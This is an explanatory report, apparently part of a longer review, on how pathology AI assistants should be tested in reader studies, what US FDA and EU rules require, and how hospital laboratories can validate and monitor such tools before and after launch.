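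Vision-language models could be more persuasive than the tools in these experiments. A heatmap or a percentage leaves the pathologist to describe the tissue, while a vision-language model can write a fluent description that supports its wrong diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues note that the human-like style of chatbots can create inappropriate trust. But a written explanation might also expose errors, for instance by mentioning glands that the pathologist can't find on the slide. Finding out which effect is stronger would require an experiment that shows pathologists the same wrong diagnoses with and without an explanation.

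The claim that human review makes a model safe should therefore be tested. An ordinary reader study may contain too few of the model's errors to test it. If a model finds 95% of 203 cancers, it misses about 10. If a pathologist catches 9 of those 10, the true share she would catch could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Researchers can add more cases that the model gets wrong, but they have to report them separately, because counting them with the rest would make the model look worse than it is.

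### What a sound reader study needs

The study should use every eligible case from the hospital over a fixed period, including slides with folds or blur. Hand-picking clear examples raises scores, and adding difficult ones, as in the Paige Prostate study, can make the tool look more useful than it would be in routine work. If extra rare cancers are added, their results should be reported separately.

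The reference standard should come from several experts who aren't also readers in the study. They should diagnose each case without seeing the model's or the readers' answers, then settle their disagreements. In the larynx study, two specialists labelled the slides separately and discussed those they disagreed on. The Paige Prostate study relied on the original hospital reports.

A study should include specialist, generalist and trainee pathologists from several hospitals and report each reader's result separately. The average result in the Paige Prostate study doesn't show that two pathologists gained the most and a specialist gained almost nothing.

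**Order and washout.** A washout is a break between readings that gives pathologists time to forget the slides. The studies above used washouts of at least two or four weeks. Half the readers should start with the model and half without it. All of Rosbach and colleagues' participants read without the model first, so practice may explain some of their improvement. If the model is intended as a second check after the pathologist's own diagnosis, the study should follow that order and include a second look without the model for comparison.

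The developer should fix the model's version, prompts, temperature and display before the first reading. If pathologists can type their own questions, the software should save every question and answer, because rewording a question can change the model's diagnosis. If the provider of a commercial model updates it halfway through the study, the readings before and after the update effectively test two different models.

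Studies should grade errors by harm, because accuracy weights all errors equally, and calling an invasive cancer a high-grade precancerous lesion is less dangerous than calling it normal. The expert panel should define the grades in advance, for example by whether the error would change treatment, delay it or have no effect. When the model drafts reports, studies should grade each wrong or missing statement that remains after the pathologist signs.

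The study should also separate the errors that the model prevents from those it causes. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) does this for four pathologists who classified lung tumours as primary or metastatic. It defines an "AI-induced" error as a case that a pathologist classified correctly alone but incorrectly with the model. If a model prevents ten unnecessary repeat biopsies and causes two missed cancers, reporting only a net gain of eight correct diagnoses would treat a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

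### How many cases?

The usual formula for estimating sensitivity is

number of cancers = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points,

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 203 cancers

If 10% of cases are cancer, a hospital needs about 2,030 consecutive cases, on average, to collect 203 cancers. Because the number of cancers varies by chance, 2,030 cases would include too few about half the time, and the hospital would need about 2,270 to be 95% sure of getting enough. The other 1,827 cases in the 2,030 would give a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points for specificity, if specificity is 93%.

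These numbers are for one overall estimate. If five hospitals each want their own estimate with the same margin, each needs 203 cancers. Extra readers don't replace extra patients. When 16 pathologists read 171 cancer slides, they produce 2,736 readings of only 171 tumours.

Detecting an improvement requires a different calculation because the number of cases needed depends on how many diagnoses change. Suppose that, of all cancers, a pathologist finds 6% only with the model and 2% only without it. A study with one reader would need about 390 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting this net gain of 4 percentage points. Using several readers can reduce that number, by an amount that depends on whether the model helps them on the same slides.

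Few pathologists would agree to read 2,000 cases twice. A practical compromise is to run the model silently on all the consecutive cases, then hold a reader study on a smaller set that includes enough cancers and enough of the model's mistakes. The silent run estimates how often the model errs in that hospital, and the reader study estimates how often pathologists catch the errors.

### What researchers should report

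Four guidelines list the details that readers need to judge such studies. Each covers a different type of study:

| Guideline | Type of study | What it asks researchers to report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, how the researchers selected and divided them, the model tested, the reference standard, and possible bias between patient groups |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Large language models in health care | Exact model version, dates of the training data, prompts and settings, how people judged the output, and the degree of human oversight |
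| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use in live care | Who used the tool and with what training, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed it, errors and harms, and changes made during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The version and intended use, how staff handled unusable inputs, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of the model's errors |

A study of a pathology assistant may need both STARD-AI, which covers the slides and diagnoses, and TRIPOD-LLM, which covers the prompts and generated text. McGenity and colleagues recommended STARD-AI in their 2024 review, when it was still in development, because so many studies left out basic information about their cases.

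Complete reporting helps readers recognise a weak study, but doesn't strengthen its evidence. A developer could test an assistant on 20 hand-picked slides, report every item in STARD-AI honestly, and still have almost no evidence that the assistant is safe to use.

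## What must a developer prove to regulators?

A developer generally can't sell a diagnostic tool in the United States or the European Union without meeting the rules for medical devices. How much evidence it needs depends on what it says the tool is for. The main US rule for software that helps diagnose disease from slides requires tests across scanners and sites, and a study of pathologists working with and without the tool. It doesn't require developers to check whether answers change when someone rewords the question. The FDA based the rule on Paige Prostate, a program that doesn't take questions, and no AI pathology assistant seems to have completed the process yet.

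### The same model can be several products

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress has excluded some software from that definition, including programs for administration and for storing patient records. It also excluded some tools that make recommendations to health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This exclusion doesn't cover software intended to analyse a medical image or a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on samples taken from the body).

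One vision-language model could therefore end up in very different legal positions:

| What the developer offers it for | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Finding similar slides for a research project | Research tool, labelled as such |
| Turning findings that a pathologist has typed into a report | Possibly not a device |
| Checking scans for blur and air bubbles | Device, but its output isn't for diagnosis |
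| Marking suspicious areas on prostate biopsies | Diagnostic device, in the category created for Paige Prostate |
| Naming any disease on any slide | Diagnostic device with no existing category |

The second row is the least certain. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that the FDA revised its position on decision-support software in January 2026, and that this could widen the use of language models in radiology. In pathology, the important distinction is probably whether the software analyses the slide image. A writing aid does so if it uses the slide to suggest a finding the pathologist missed, but not if it only rearranges her words.

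An assistant built into an approved slide viewer still needs its own authorisation, because the FDA category for viewers explicitly excludes software that analyses images with AI.

Developers use these distinctions. SelectScience's *Modella AI’s generative AI co-pilot PathChat receives FDA breakthrough device designation* (2025) labels PathChat 2a "research use only", while PathChat DX is the version the company has taken to the FDA. The label describes the software's intended use and isn't evidence that either version is more accurate.

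### Why a tool that answers anything is hard to fit

A device label has to state the tissue, the input, the output and the user. This is easy for a program that marks prostate biopsies as suspicious or not. It is harder for a vision-language assistant that accepts any slide and any question. A 2024 FDA presentation lists such open-ended inputs and outputs as a reason why intended use is hard to define.

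The evidence required also grows with the number of claims. Estimating sensitivity for one disease takes 203 cases, as worked out earlier, so testing all 304 of HiPath's terms would take up to about 62,000 positive findings. For the rarest terms, nobody has 203 cases. A developer could limit the claim to common diagnoses, but the software would then have to recognise when a case falls outside it.

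Conversation makes this harder because a series of natural follow-up questions can move from diagnosis to treatment. A pathologist might ask whether a biopsy contains cancer, then ask for the grade, then ask which drug the patient should get.

One language-model device has passed FDA review by keeping its function narrow. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the FDA cleared UpDoc V1.0, an insulin-management tool, on 23 December 2025. The device's maker announced the clearance six months later, so the Congressional Research Service still wrote in June 2026 that no generative device appeared to have authorisation. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

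A pathology equivalent might use a tested classifier to choose the diagnosis and a language model only to phrase it. This would be much easier to validate, though the developer would still have to check that the language model doesn't add findings. It would also lose most of an assistant's appeal, which is the ability to answer questions nobody planned for.

### De Novo and 510(k)

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II, and they have two main routes to market.

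The 510(k) route requires a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The developer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate in intended use, technology and performance. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

The FDA authorized Paige Prostate through the De Novo route in September 2021, creating a new device category with conditions called special controls. Later devices of the same type with the same intended use can apply through 510(k). Ibex Medical Analytics' Galen Second Read, also called Ibex Prostate Detect, was the first to do so, in January 2025. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) says the software sends alerts for suspicious cases and slides and adds a heatmap. In Ibex's studies, the heatmap had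 a positive predictive value of 99.6%, which doesn't show how many cancers it left unmarked.

An assistant that answers free-text questions about any organ would have trouble using either product as a predicate because its intended use is much broader. It would probably need its own De Novo request. The FDA would write new special controls around the first such product it authorized, and later products of the same type would have to meet them.

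Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) explains that the FDA treats slide-reading software as part of an in vitro diagnostic test that begins with the biopsy, whereas it reviews X-ray software as a standalone product. Reviewers of slide-reading software therefore look at the stain, the scanner and the laboratory's methods as well as the model, which companies that know radiology may not expect. Adding a scanner to the label usually requires more validation.

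### The special controls

The US government publishes the full conditions in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*. They cover four main things.

**The label** must name the specimen type, the users and the scanners, and describe when the device may fail, such as when image quality is poor. It must also state that the device is an adjunct and that users must still do the full standard evaluation of the slide. A tool that let pathologists skip slides it classified as benign would therefore not fit this category.

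The training data must include difficult cases and the variation the device is likely to encounter, such as different fixation times, processing techniques, sites and patient groups.

To show **precision**, the developer has to measure how much results vary between operators, scanners and sites, and between repeat scans on one scanner. Suppose a technician scans one biopsy slide three times on each of two scanners. The software calls it suspicious in all three scans from the first scanner, but in only one of three from the second. The mixed results from the second scanner show variation within a scanner, and the difference between the two scanners' results shows variation between scanners. The developer measures both by averaging over many slides.

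To prove clinical performance, a developer must run a study in which the intended users read slides with and without the device. The study needs enough cases in each relevant subset, such as difficult diagnoses, for the developer to give a margin of error for that subset.

Several of the studies in earlier sections would fail these conditions, but the rule sets no minimum for sensitivity or for the number of cases or hospitals. The data must be "acceptable, as determined by FDA", so a developer learns what is enough from published decisions on earlier devices and from talking to the agency. The rule also requires an independent validation set, but does not explicitly require its slides to come from hospitals that supplied no training data.

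### How many slide-reading algorithms has the FDA authorised?

Innolitics counted seven such devices up to April 2026, out of 51 AI devices in pathology and related fields. Four of the seven date from 2004 to 2009 and score immunohistochemistry stains, which mark particular proteins. The other three are Paige Prostate, Galen Second Read and ArteraAI Prostate, which predicts how a patient's cancer is likely to respond to treatment.

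The count is now at least eight. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists ArteraAI Breast, another prognostic tool, as cleared on 4 May 2026. Including software that checks scan quality would add a ninth, from Leica, although the FDA specifies that the output of such software isn't for diagnosis. Hologic's software for cervical smears, authorised in January 2024, would be a tenth, but it examines loose cells instead of slices of tissue.

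Only two of these products detect cancer on ordinary stained tissue, and both are for the prostate. Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* lists no other products in Paige Prostate's category. None of the ten appears to be an assistant that answers questions in free text.

The FDA's list of AI devices is an awkward way to check this. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), it had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, most of them in radiology. It is also incomplete. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA plans to look for ways to tag devices built on foundation models, which would make the search much easier.

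### PathChat DX and other candidates

Modella AI announced in January 2025 that PathChat DX had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. The FDA gives this designation to devices that could offer significant advantages over existing care. The developer gets more contact with the agency and a faster review. The designation is not clearance, so the developer must still apply for authorisation and supply evidence to support the application.

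No later FDA decision on PathChat DX seems to be public. AstraZeneca bought its developer, Modella AI, in January 2026, and Nordic Life Science's *AstraZeneca acquires Modella AI* (2026) describes plans to use Modella's models in cancer drug research. The announcement also mentions diagnostics, so work on PathChat DX may be continuing.

Two other designations followed in March 2026. One went to PathAssist Derm, which PathAI designed to analyse slides of skin lesions (PathAI, 2026). The other went to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a radiology tool that is closer in kind to PathChat. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes it as a vision-language model that assesses an X-ray and drafts the report. Preliminary data showed an 18% improvement in reading efficiency. If the FDA authorises Cognita Chest X-Ray, the decision summary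 will probably be the best available guide to what a pathology assistant would have to prove.

### What the FDA may want from generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that generate text or other content. The agency stresses on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA took years to move from discussion paper to guidance in its earlier work on AI, so formal policy could be a long way off.

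The paper proposes to rate each function of a device on two scales: how independently it acts, from giving information to acting unsupervised, and how much harm a wrong output could do. A draft line such as "consistent with invasive carcinoma" only gives information, but a surgeon may operate based on it, so it would presumably rank high for potential harm. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output can also be riskier for a generalist than for a specialist. That fits the larynx study, in which the less experienced pathologists followed the model's mistakes.

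Testing would come in two stages. The first is benchmarking, which means large-scale testing without patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the FDA might choose from, depending on the device. Several match faults described in earlier sections:

- repeated runs, paraphrased questions and long conversations
- calibration, with false confidence counted as a safety failure
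- staying within the intended use, with needless refusals also counted as failures
- performance in different groups of patients
- for agents, noticing when a tool returns an error

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could range from a retrospective test on real patients' data to a prospective study, with more required for riskier devices. The developer would have to test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and screen layout, because results for the underlying model alone don't show how the product behaves. The paper also names data contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks. This is a serious problem in pathology because many training sets and tests draw on TCGA.

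Free-text answers are also hard to mark because a slide can have several acceptable descriptions. The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. It would also allow marking by a language model that is independent of the developer. The marking software in CaseScope was stricter than people, so any such model would need to be validated against pathologists. A text-only model also can't check whether the reference answer matches the slide.

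Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a more basic objection. The paper discusses how to test devices against acceptance criteria but doesn't explain how a developer should set them for a product whose output varies. For example, a developer can't tell from the paper whether an assistant passes if its diagnosis changes on 3% of slides when someone rewords the question.

### Can monitoring replace some of the evidence?

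The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a premarket study tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted and costs companies less before they have any revenue. Its clients would benefit, but the argument is reasonable because stains, scanners and models all change over time. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

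The trade looks less attractive for cancer diagnosis, because errors can stay hidden. A bad dose recommended by an insulin tool may show up in the patient's blood sugar within hours, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the disease has progressed.

Monitoring would therefore depend on clinicians re-reading a sample of cases, which is one of the FDA's suggestions. If a tool reads 20,000 biopsies a year and misses 100 cancers, pathologists who re-read a random 5% of the cases can expect to find 5 of the 100. That gives a rough estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't help the other 95 patients. Monitoring would work better for a tool whose errors someone notices quickly, such as one that flags blurred scans.

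### Changing a model after clearance

A significant change to a device after FDA review can require a new submission, unless it follows a predetermined change control plan that the developer agreed with the FDA in advance. The plan describes what the developer will modify and how it will test the result. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

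In pathology, some of these plans cover software that only displays slides. MLO's *PathAI receives FDA Breakthrough Designation for PathAssist Derm* (2026) describes PathAI's AISight Dx as the first pathology image management system cleared with one. Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026) reports that Proscia's viewer was also cleared with one in August 2026. The FDA's 2025 authorisation of ArteraAI Prostate, which analyses slides, included a plan for adding scanners.

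A plan for a diagnostic assistant would need stricter tests. Suppose an update corrects 12 wrong diagnoses in a set of 1,000 slides but makes 8 correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points, so a plan that required only that accuracy not fall would allow the update, even if all eight new errors were missed melanomas. The plan should limit errors for each important disease and require the developer to examine every diagnosis that changed.

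Proving reliability to regulators is harder if the developer rents its language model from another company, which may update the model on its own schedule. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect and respond to such updates. It has also suggested that model companies could voluntarily file confidential details, such as where their training data came from and commitments to announce updates, for device makers to cite in their applications. Until something like this exists, the obvious protection is a contract that keeps the model version from changing.

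### The European Union

The EU's *In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation* has applied since May 2022. Like US law, it starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Software for diagnosing cancer falls into class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it before sale. A class C product already sold under the previous rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if its manufacturer has met certain conditions, including applying to a notified body by 26 May 2026.

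The manufacturer has to provide three kinds of performance evidence:

1. Scientific validity, meaning that what the device detects is linked to the disease. This is easy for a tumour that pathologists already recognise by eye, and harder for a claim to predict a mutation from the tissue's appearance.
2. Analytical performance, meaning that the device detects it accurately and repeatably, including when something interferes with the sample.
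3. Clinical performance, meaning that the results match patients' actual condition, in measures such as sensitivity and predictive value.

The manufacturer must also keep collecting performance data after the launch.

The EU's *AI Act* adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI diagnostics that a notified body must assess, such as software for diagnosing cancer. The developer must manage risks, keep logs, and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is for. The system must be accurate, robust, and designed to allow effective human oversight. The Act mentions automation bias, so a developer can't assume that a pathologist will catch every mistake. Like the American change plans, it allows changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment.

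The Act, as passed in 2024, applies these high-risk duties to medical products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving these products until August 2028 to comply, so a developer planning a launch between those dates needs to check the amended text.

### Which known faults do the rules cover?

The third column below covers ideas from the FDA's discussion paper, which bind nobody.

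| Fault | US rule for slide software | FDA's 2026 ideas | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on poor images | Label must warn of them; no set levels of damage to test | General robustness tests | Interference and robustness; no set levels |
| Worse results at another site | Tests across scanners and sites | Generalisability tests | Data must suit the intended setting |
| Answers that ignore the slide | No separate test | No separate element | No separate test |
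| Answers that change with wording | Repeat scans only | Repeated runs and paraphrases | Repeatability; no set test of wording |
| Misleading confidence | No separate test | Calibration | No set test of calibration |
| Missed rare diseases | Difficult cases and relevant subsets | Patient subgroups | Representative data |
| Pathologists misled by the tool | Study with and without the device | May judge pathologist and device together | Human oversight, including automation bias |

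The gap in the third row matters less for Paige Prostate than it would for an assistant that gives written answers. The US rule requires the developer to test whether the software finds and marks the right areas of a slide, which a program couldn't do without using the image. A written answer such as "moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma" doesn't identify an area of the slide, so an assistant could pass an accuracy test largely by favoring common diagnoses.

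Regulators could ask that an assistant mark the tissue behind each finding, and score the marks as they do for a heatmap. This would catch some failures, but a model might mark the tumour correctly and still base its grade on the wording of the question. The wrong-slide test checks the answer itself, by swapping images between patients who have different diagnoses and seeing whether the answer changes. The developer can reuse its validation set for this, so the test needs no new slides or extra reading by pathologists.

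## What must a laboratory check before and during use?

When a regulator authorises a product, it relies on tests of slides that the developer supplied. A laboratory's stains, scanners, patients and habits may be different, so it has to test the product on its own cases before using it on patients, which is called local validation. In the United States, this is required by the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory quality. The requirement applies whether or not the FDA has approved the product, according to *How to validate AI algorithms in anatomic pathology* by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories.

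The scanner alone can greatly affect a program's performance. In *Recommendation statement for the validation implementation and clinical application of artificial intelligence*, Silberman, Parwani and colleagues cite a program for finding dividing cells whose F1 score differed by 20% to 40% between three scanners that had scanned the same slides. The FDA's 2021 authorisation of Paige Prostate covered only one scanner model. In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, Allerton (2026) writes that many hospitals use AI without confirming that anyone has validated it for their scanners, but gives no figures.

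### The guideline for slide scanning

Laboratories already have a standard procedure for a related task, checking that pathologists can diagnose from scans as well as from glass slides. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current guideline from the College of American Pathologists (CAP). A laboratory should use at least 60 cases that reflect its normal work, and 20 more if it also plans to scan special stains. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart. If the two diagnoses agree in less than 95% of cases, the laboratory should find out why.

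Agreement averaged 85% in the two studies with fewer than 60 cases and about 93% in larger ones, regardless of size. The 95% figure is close to the average agreement across 33 studies, and Evans and colleagues stress that it isn't a pass mark. The two-week break is a compromise, since pathologists in one experiment still recognised 40% of the cases after two weeks and 31% after four.

This procedure can't validate an algorithm, because it compares a pathologist's diagnosis from the glass slide with her own diagnosis from the digital image. If she calls a cancer benign both times, that counts as agreement. A model produces no glass-slide diagnosis, so the laboratory has to compare its output with a reference diagnosis. The guideline explicitly excludes automated image analysis, and 60 cases would be too few anyway. If 10% of them are cancer, a model that detects all six could still miss up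 to 39% of cancers.

Silberman and colleagues recommend validating the scanning first and then the algorithm, on every scanner model the laboratory uses. For a second scanner, they accept a shortcut: scanning the same slides on both machines and comparing the algorithm's results. They suggest 95% agreement as one possible threshold, but this percentage can mislead when cancer is uncommon. Suppose the algorithm flags 10 of 200 slides on the old scanner and none on the new one. The results agree on 95% of slides, even though the algorithm detects nothing on the new scanner. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0, meaning the results agree no more than chance would predict.

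### What professional bodies say about AI

The laboratory's medical director decides how many cases to use and what pass marks to require when validating an algorithm. Neither CAP nor CLIA specifies these. CAP's AI committee is writing a guide to validation and monitoring, and *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that the committee planned to submit it to a journal in 2026. In a University of Pittsburgh article, the committee's chair, Matthew Hanna, says he and his colleagues are "still wrapping our heads around how we validate these systems".

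CAP's inspection checklist is more concrete about scanning than about AI. Newitt (2026) describes a revised digital pathology section, which CAP released in December 2025 partly because of developments in AI. In CAP's *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025), a CAP official says laboratories should monitor measures such as system downtime, failed scans, and differences between diagnoses from glass slides and from scans. These measures could all stay the same even if an AI model started missing cancers.

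In a position statement, Britain's Royal College of Pathologists supports the use of AI and promises more detailed guidelines on evaluation, quality assurance and audit. Its Australasian counterpart has issued guidelines with a checklist for AI tools, according to Fletcher's *Pathologists' guide to artificial intelligence* (2025).

Silberman and colleagues give the most specific advice, recommending a reference standard from at least three pathologists for most algorithms whose output a pathologist can check by eye. They accept a single pathologist when a laboratory is only confirming that an already validated tool works for its own staff. Using one pathologist is practical for a small hospital, but the laboratory then can't tell the model's errors from that pathologist's habits.

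### Tools that a laboratory builds or changes

Under CLIA, a laboratory that uses an FDA-authorised test unchanged must verify the manufacturer's performance claims. If it builds or modifies a test, it must establish the performance itself, including the effect of anything that interferes with the result. Running a prostate tool on a scanner not listed on its label would probably count as a modification, and rewriting an assistant's built-in prompt might too.

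In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate these laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule on 31 March 2025. He held that Congress had given oversight of laboratory testing to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs CLIA, and not to the FDA (Venable, *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule*, 2025). Axios' *Court tosses lab developed test rule* (2025) reports that laboratories had expected the rule to cost them more than $1 billion a year.

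The ruling doesn't exempt companies that sell diagnostic software. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a program that a laboratory writes for itself, because the case was about laboratory tests in general and software can itself be a device. If such a program counts as a laboratory-developed test, no outside body has to review the evidence before the laboratory first uses the program on a patient, and an inspector may see that evidence only later.

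CLIA may change. In July 2026 the government asked for comments on updating it. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS seeks broad stakeholder input on CLIA regulations* lists in-house tests, AI interpretation and "data only" facilities among the topics, the last of which analyse images or other data without handling the specimen, as a cloud-based pathology service would. ADLM (2026), a professional association for laboratory medicine, replied that AI should meet the same validation and monitoring standards as other laboratory tests.

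CMS seemed to be moving the other way in its payment proposals that month. According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026), it proposed to treat some analyses of digital slides as outside CLIA, while CAP wants CLIA to cover them. A laboratory that sends slides to an outside AI service should check the final rules, because the service may not have to meet laboratory standards.

Under Article 5(5) of the European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, a hospital can make and use its own diagnostic device without a notified body's assessment, provided it doesn't supply the device to another organisation or make it on an industrial scale. The hospital still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements, run a quality system, publish a declaration about the device and review how the device performs in use. From the end of 2030, it will also have to justify why no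 equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

### An acceptance test for a prostate-biopsy assistant

Suppose a hospital examines prostate biopsies from 100 patients a month, 40 of whom have cancer. It wants to use a vision-language assistant as a second check. The pathologist records her diagnosis, then the assistant reads the slides and reports cancer, no cancer or "unable to answer". The medical director signs off this test plan before anyone sees a result:

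| Part | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | The latest 500 patients, 200 with cancer | At most 12 cancers missed and 75 false alarms |
| Past oversights | 30 cancers that a pathologist at first overlooked | At least 15 found |
| Degraded slides | 60 slides, rescanned slightly out of focus and then restained too pale | Diagnosis changes on at most 3 slides |
| Unreadable slides | The same 60, badly out of focus | Assistant declines at least 57 |
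| Rare forms | 30 cancers that look unusual, and 10 cancer-free slides with a fragment of bladder | At most 2 cancers missed and 1 false alarm |
| Repeated prompts | 100 slides, with the same question five times and then in five other wordings | Diagnosis changes on at most 2 slides |
| Wrong request form | 100 slides, each with a form describing a patient with the opposite diagnosis | Diagnosis changes on at most 2 slides |

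The plan also fixes the model version, prompt and temperature. Two prostate specialists re-read every case where the assistant and the original report differ, plus a random tenth of the others.

The hospital sets the limit of 12 missed cancers based on the errors it is willing to risk. An assistant that really misses 10% of cancers would pass this part only about 3% of the time, while one that misses 4% would pass 94% of the time. The limit on false alarms is looser because a false alarm leads only to a second look, and because Paige Prostate flagged 22% of cancer-free patients in the study described earlier.

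The 30 cancers that pathologists missed in the past matter most, because a second check is useful only if it catches such cancers. The rare forms include cancers whose cells look harmless and tumours shrunk by hormone treatment. The hospital lists a form as untested if it has only a few examples of it.

Many current models would fail the repeated-prompt requirement, since rewording the prompt changed far more than 2% of answers in the tests described earlier. The hospital could drop this requirement if it fixed the wording in its software, but then pathologists shouldn't be able to type their own questions.

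Suppose the assistant misses 9 cancers and raises 58 false alarms, both within the limits, but fails because it changes its diagnosis on 11 of the 60 pale slides. The director can't decide afterward that 11 is acceptable. The hospital could reject the assistant or send it back to the supplier. It could also restrict the assistant to slides that pass a stain check, but it would have to test that arrangement on new slides and count how many patients the check excludes.

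A repaired version also needs to be tested on new cases, because the supplier may have tuned it to the old ones. Even with new cases, repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate assistant will pass by chance. An assistant that misses 10% of cancers has about a 3% chance of passing the first part on a single try, but about a 28% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts.

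After an assistant passes testing on archived cases, the laboratory runs it silently on live cases for a month. This tests things that archived cases can't, such as whether each answer reaches the right patient's record and what happens when the network fails.

### What to watch after launch

The obvious measure is how often the assistant agrees with the final diagnosis. In the invented test, it was right for 433 of 500 patients, or 87%. With 100 patients a month, chance alone would move the monthly rate between about 80% and 93%, so the laboratory should investigate any month below 80%.

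However, overall agreement is a poor way to detect missed cancers. If the assistant's miss rate doubled from 4.5% to 9%, it would miss about two more cancers a month, but agreement would fall by less than two percentage points. The hospital should therefore count missed cancers separately and add them up over several months. The final diagnosis also isn't fully independent of the assistant, because the pathologist may have changed her mind after seeing its answer. The diagnosis she recorded beforehand is a better comparison, as is a random sample that a colleague re-reads without seeing either answer.

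The override rate, or how often pathologists reject the assistant's answer, is harder to interpret. A rise could mean the assistant has got worse. If pathologists reject 80% of its alarms in January and 30% in June, and the software hasn't changed, they may be seeing more real cancers or they may have stopped checking the alarms. A colleague can re-read the accepted alarms to find out which. Few laboratories seem to have published override rates or long-term accuracy for AI in routine use, so a new laboratory has little to compare its own figures with.

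### Finding out what changed

A set of 50 control cases can show where a change came from, if the hospital keeps the image files, the glass slides and the tissue blocks:

| What the hospital repeats | What a changed diagnosis suggests |
|---|---|
| The assistant's reading of the stored files | The model, prompt or settings changed |
| Scans of the same glass slides | The scanner changed, or the stain has faded |
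| Fresh sections from the same blocks | Cutting or staining changed, or the new section shows different tissue |

Rerunning the model on stored scans takes little enough effort to do every night. The hospital should make new scans after each scanner repair or software update, and cut fresh sections after a change of stain supplier.

The nightly run is the main way to detect unannounced updates to a cloud supplier's model. If the model gives repeatable answers at temperature 0, any changed diagnosis on an old file is a warning. But even if all 50 control answers stay the same, an update could have changed up to about 6% of diagnoses on similar slides. The contract should therefore name the exact model version and require the supplier to give notice before any change and to keep the old version available while the hospital repeats its acceptance test. These terms are needed even if the regulator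 has approved the update in advance under a change control plan.

### Incidents and switching off

To investigate a missed cancer months later, the hospital needs a record of the image file, model version, prompt, answer, and the pathologist's diagnosis before and after seeing the model's answer. Without this record, an error caused by the model looks like a human mistake. Staff should also report near misses, such as a confident answer about the wrong patient's slide, because they are more common than harm and reveal the same faults.

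The supplier needs these reports too, since it can see patterns across hospitals. In the United States, hospitals must tell the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury. They must also report the deaths to the FDA.

Someone on duty must have the authority to switch the assistant off without waiting for a committee. Switching it off is easy when it serves as a second check, because pathologists still diagnose every case themselves. A hospital that uses the assistant to release cases without review would need enough pathologists to take over those cases the same day.

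Switching off the model doesn't help patients whose results have already gone out. If a nightly check passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the hospital has to re-read one day's cases. With a monthly check, it may have to recall 100 patients' slides.
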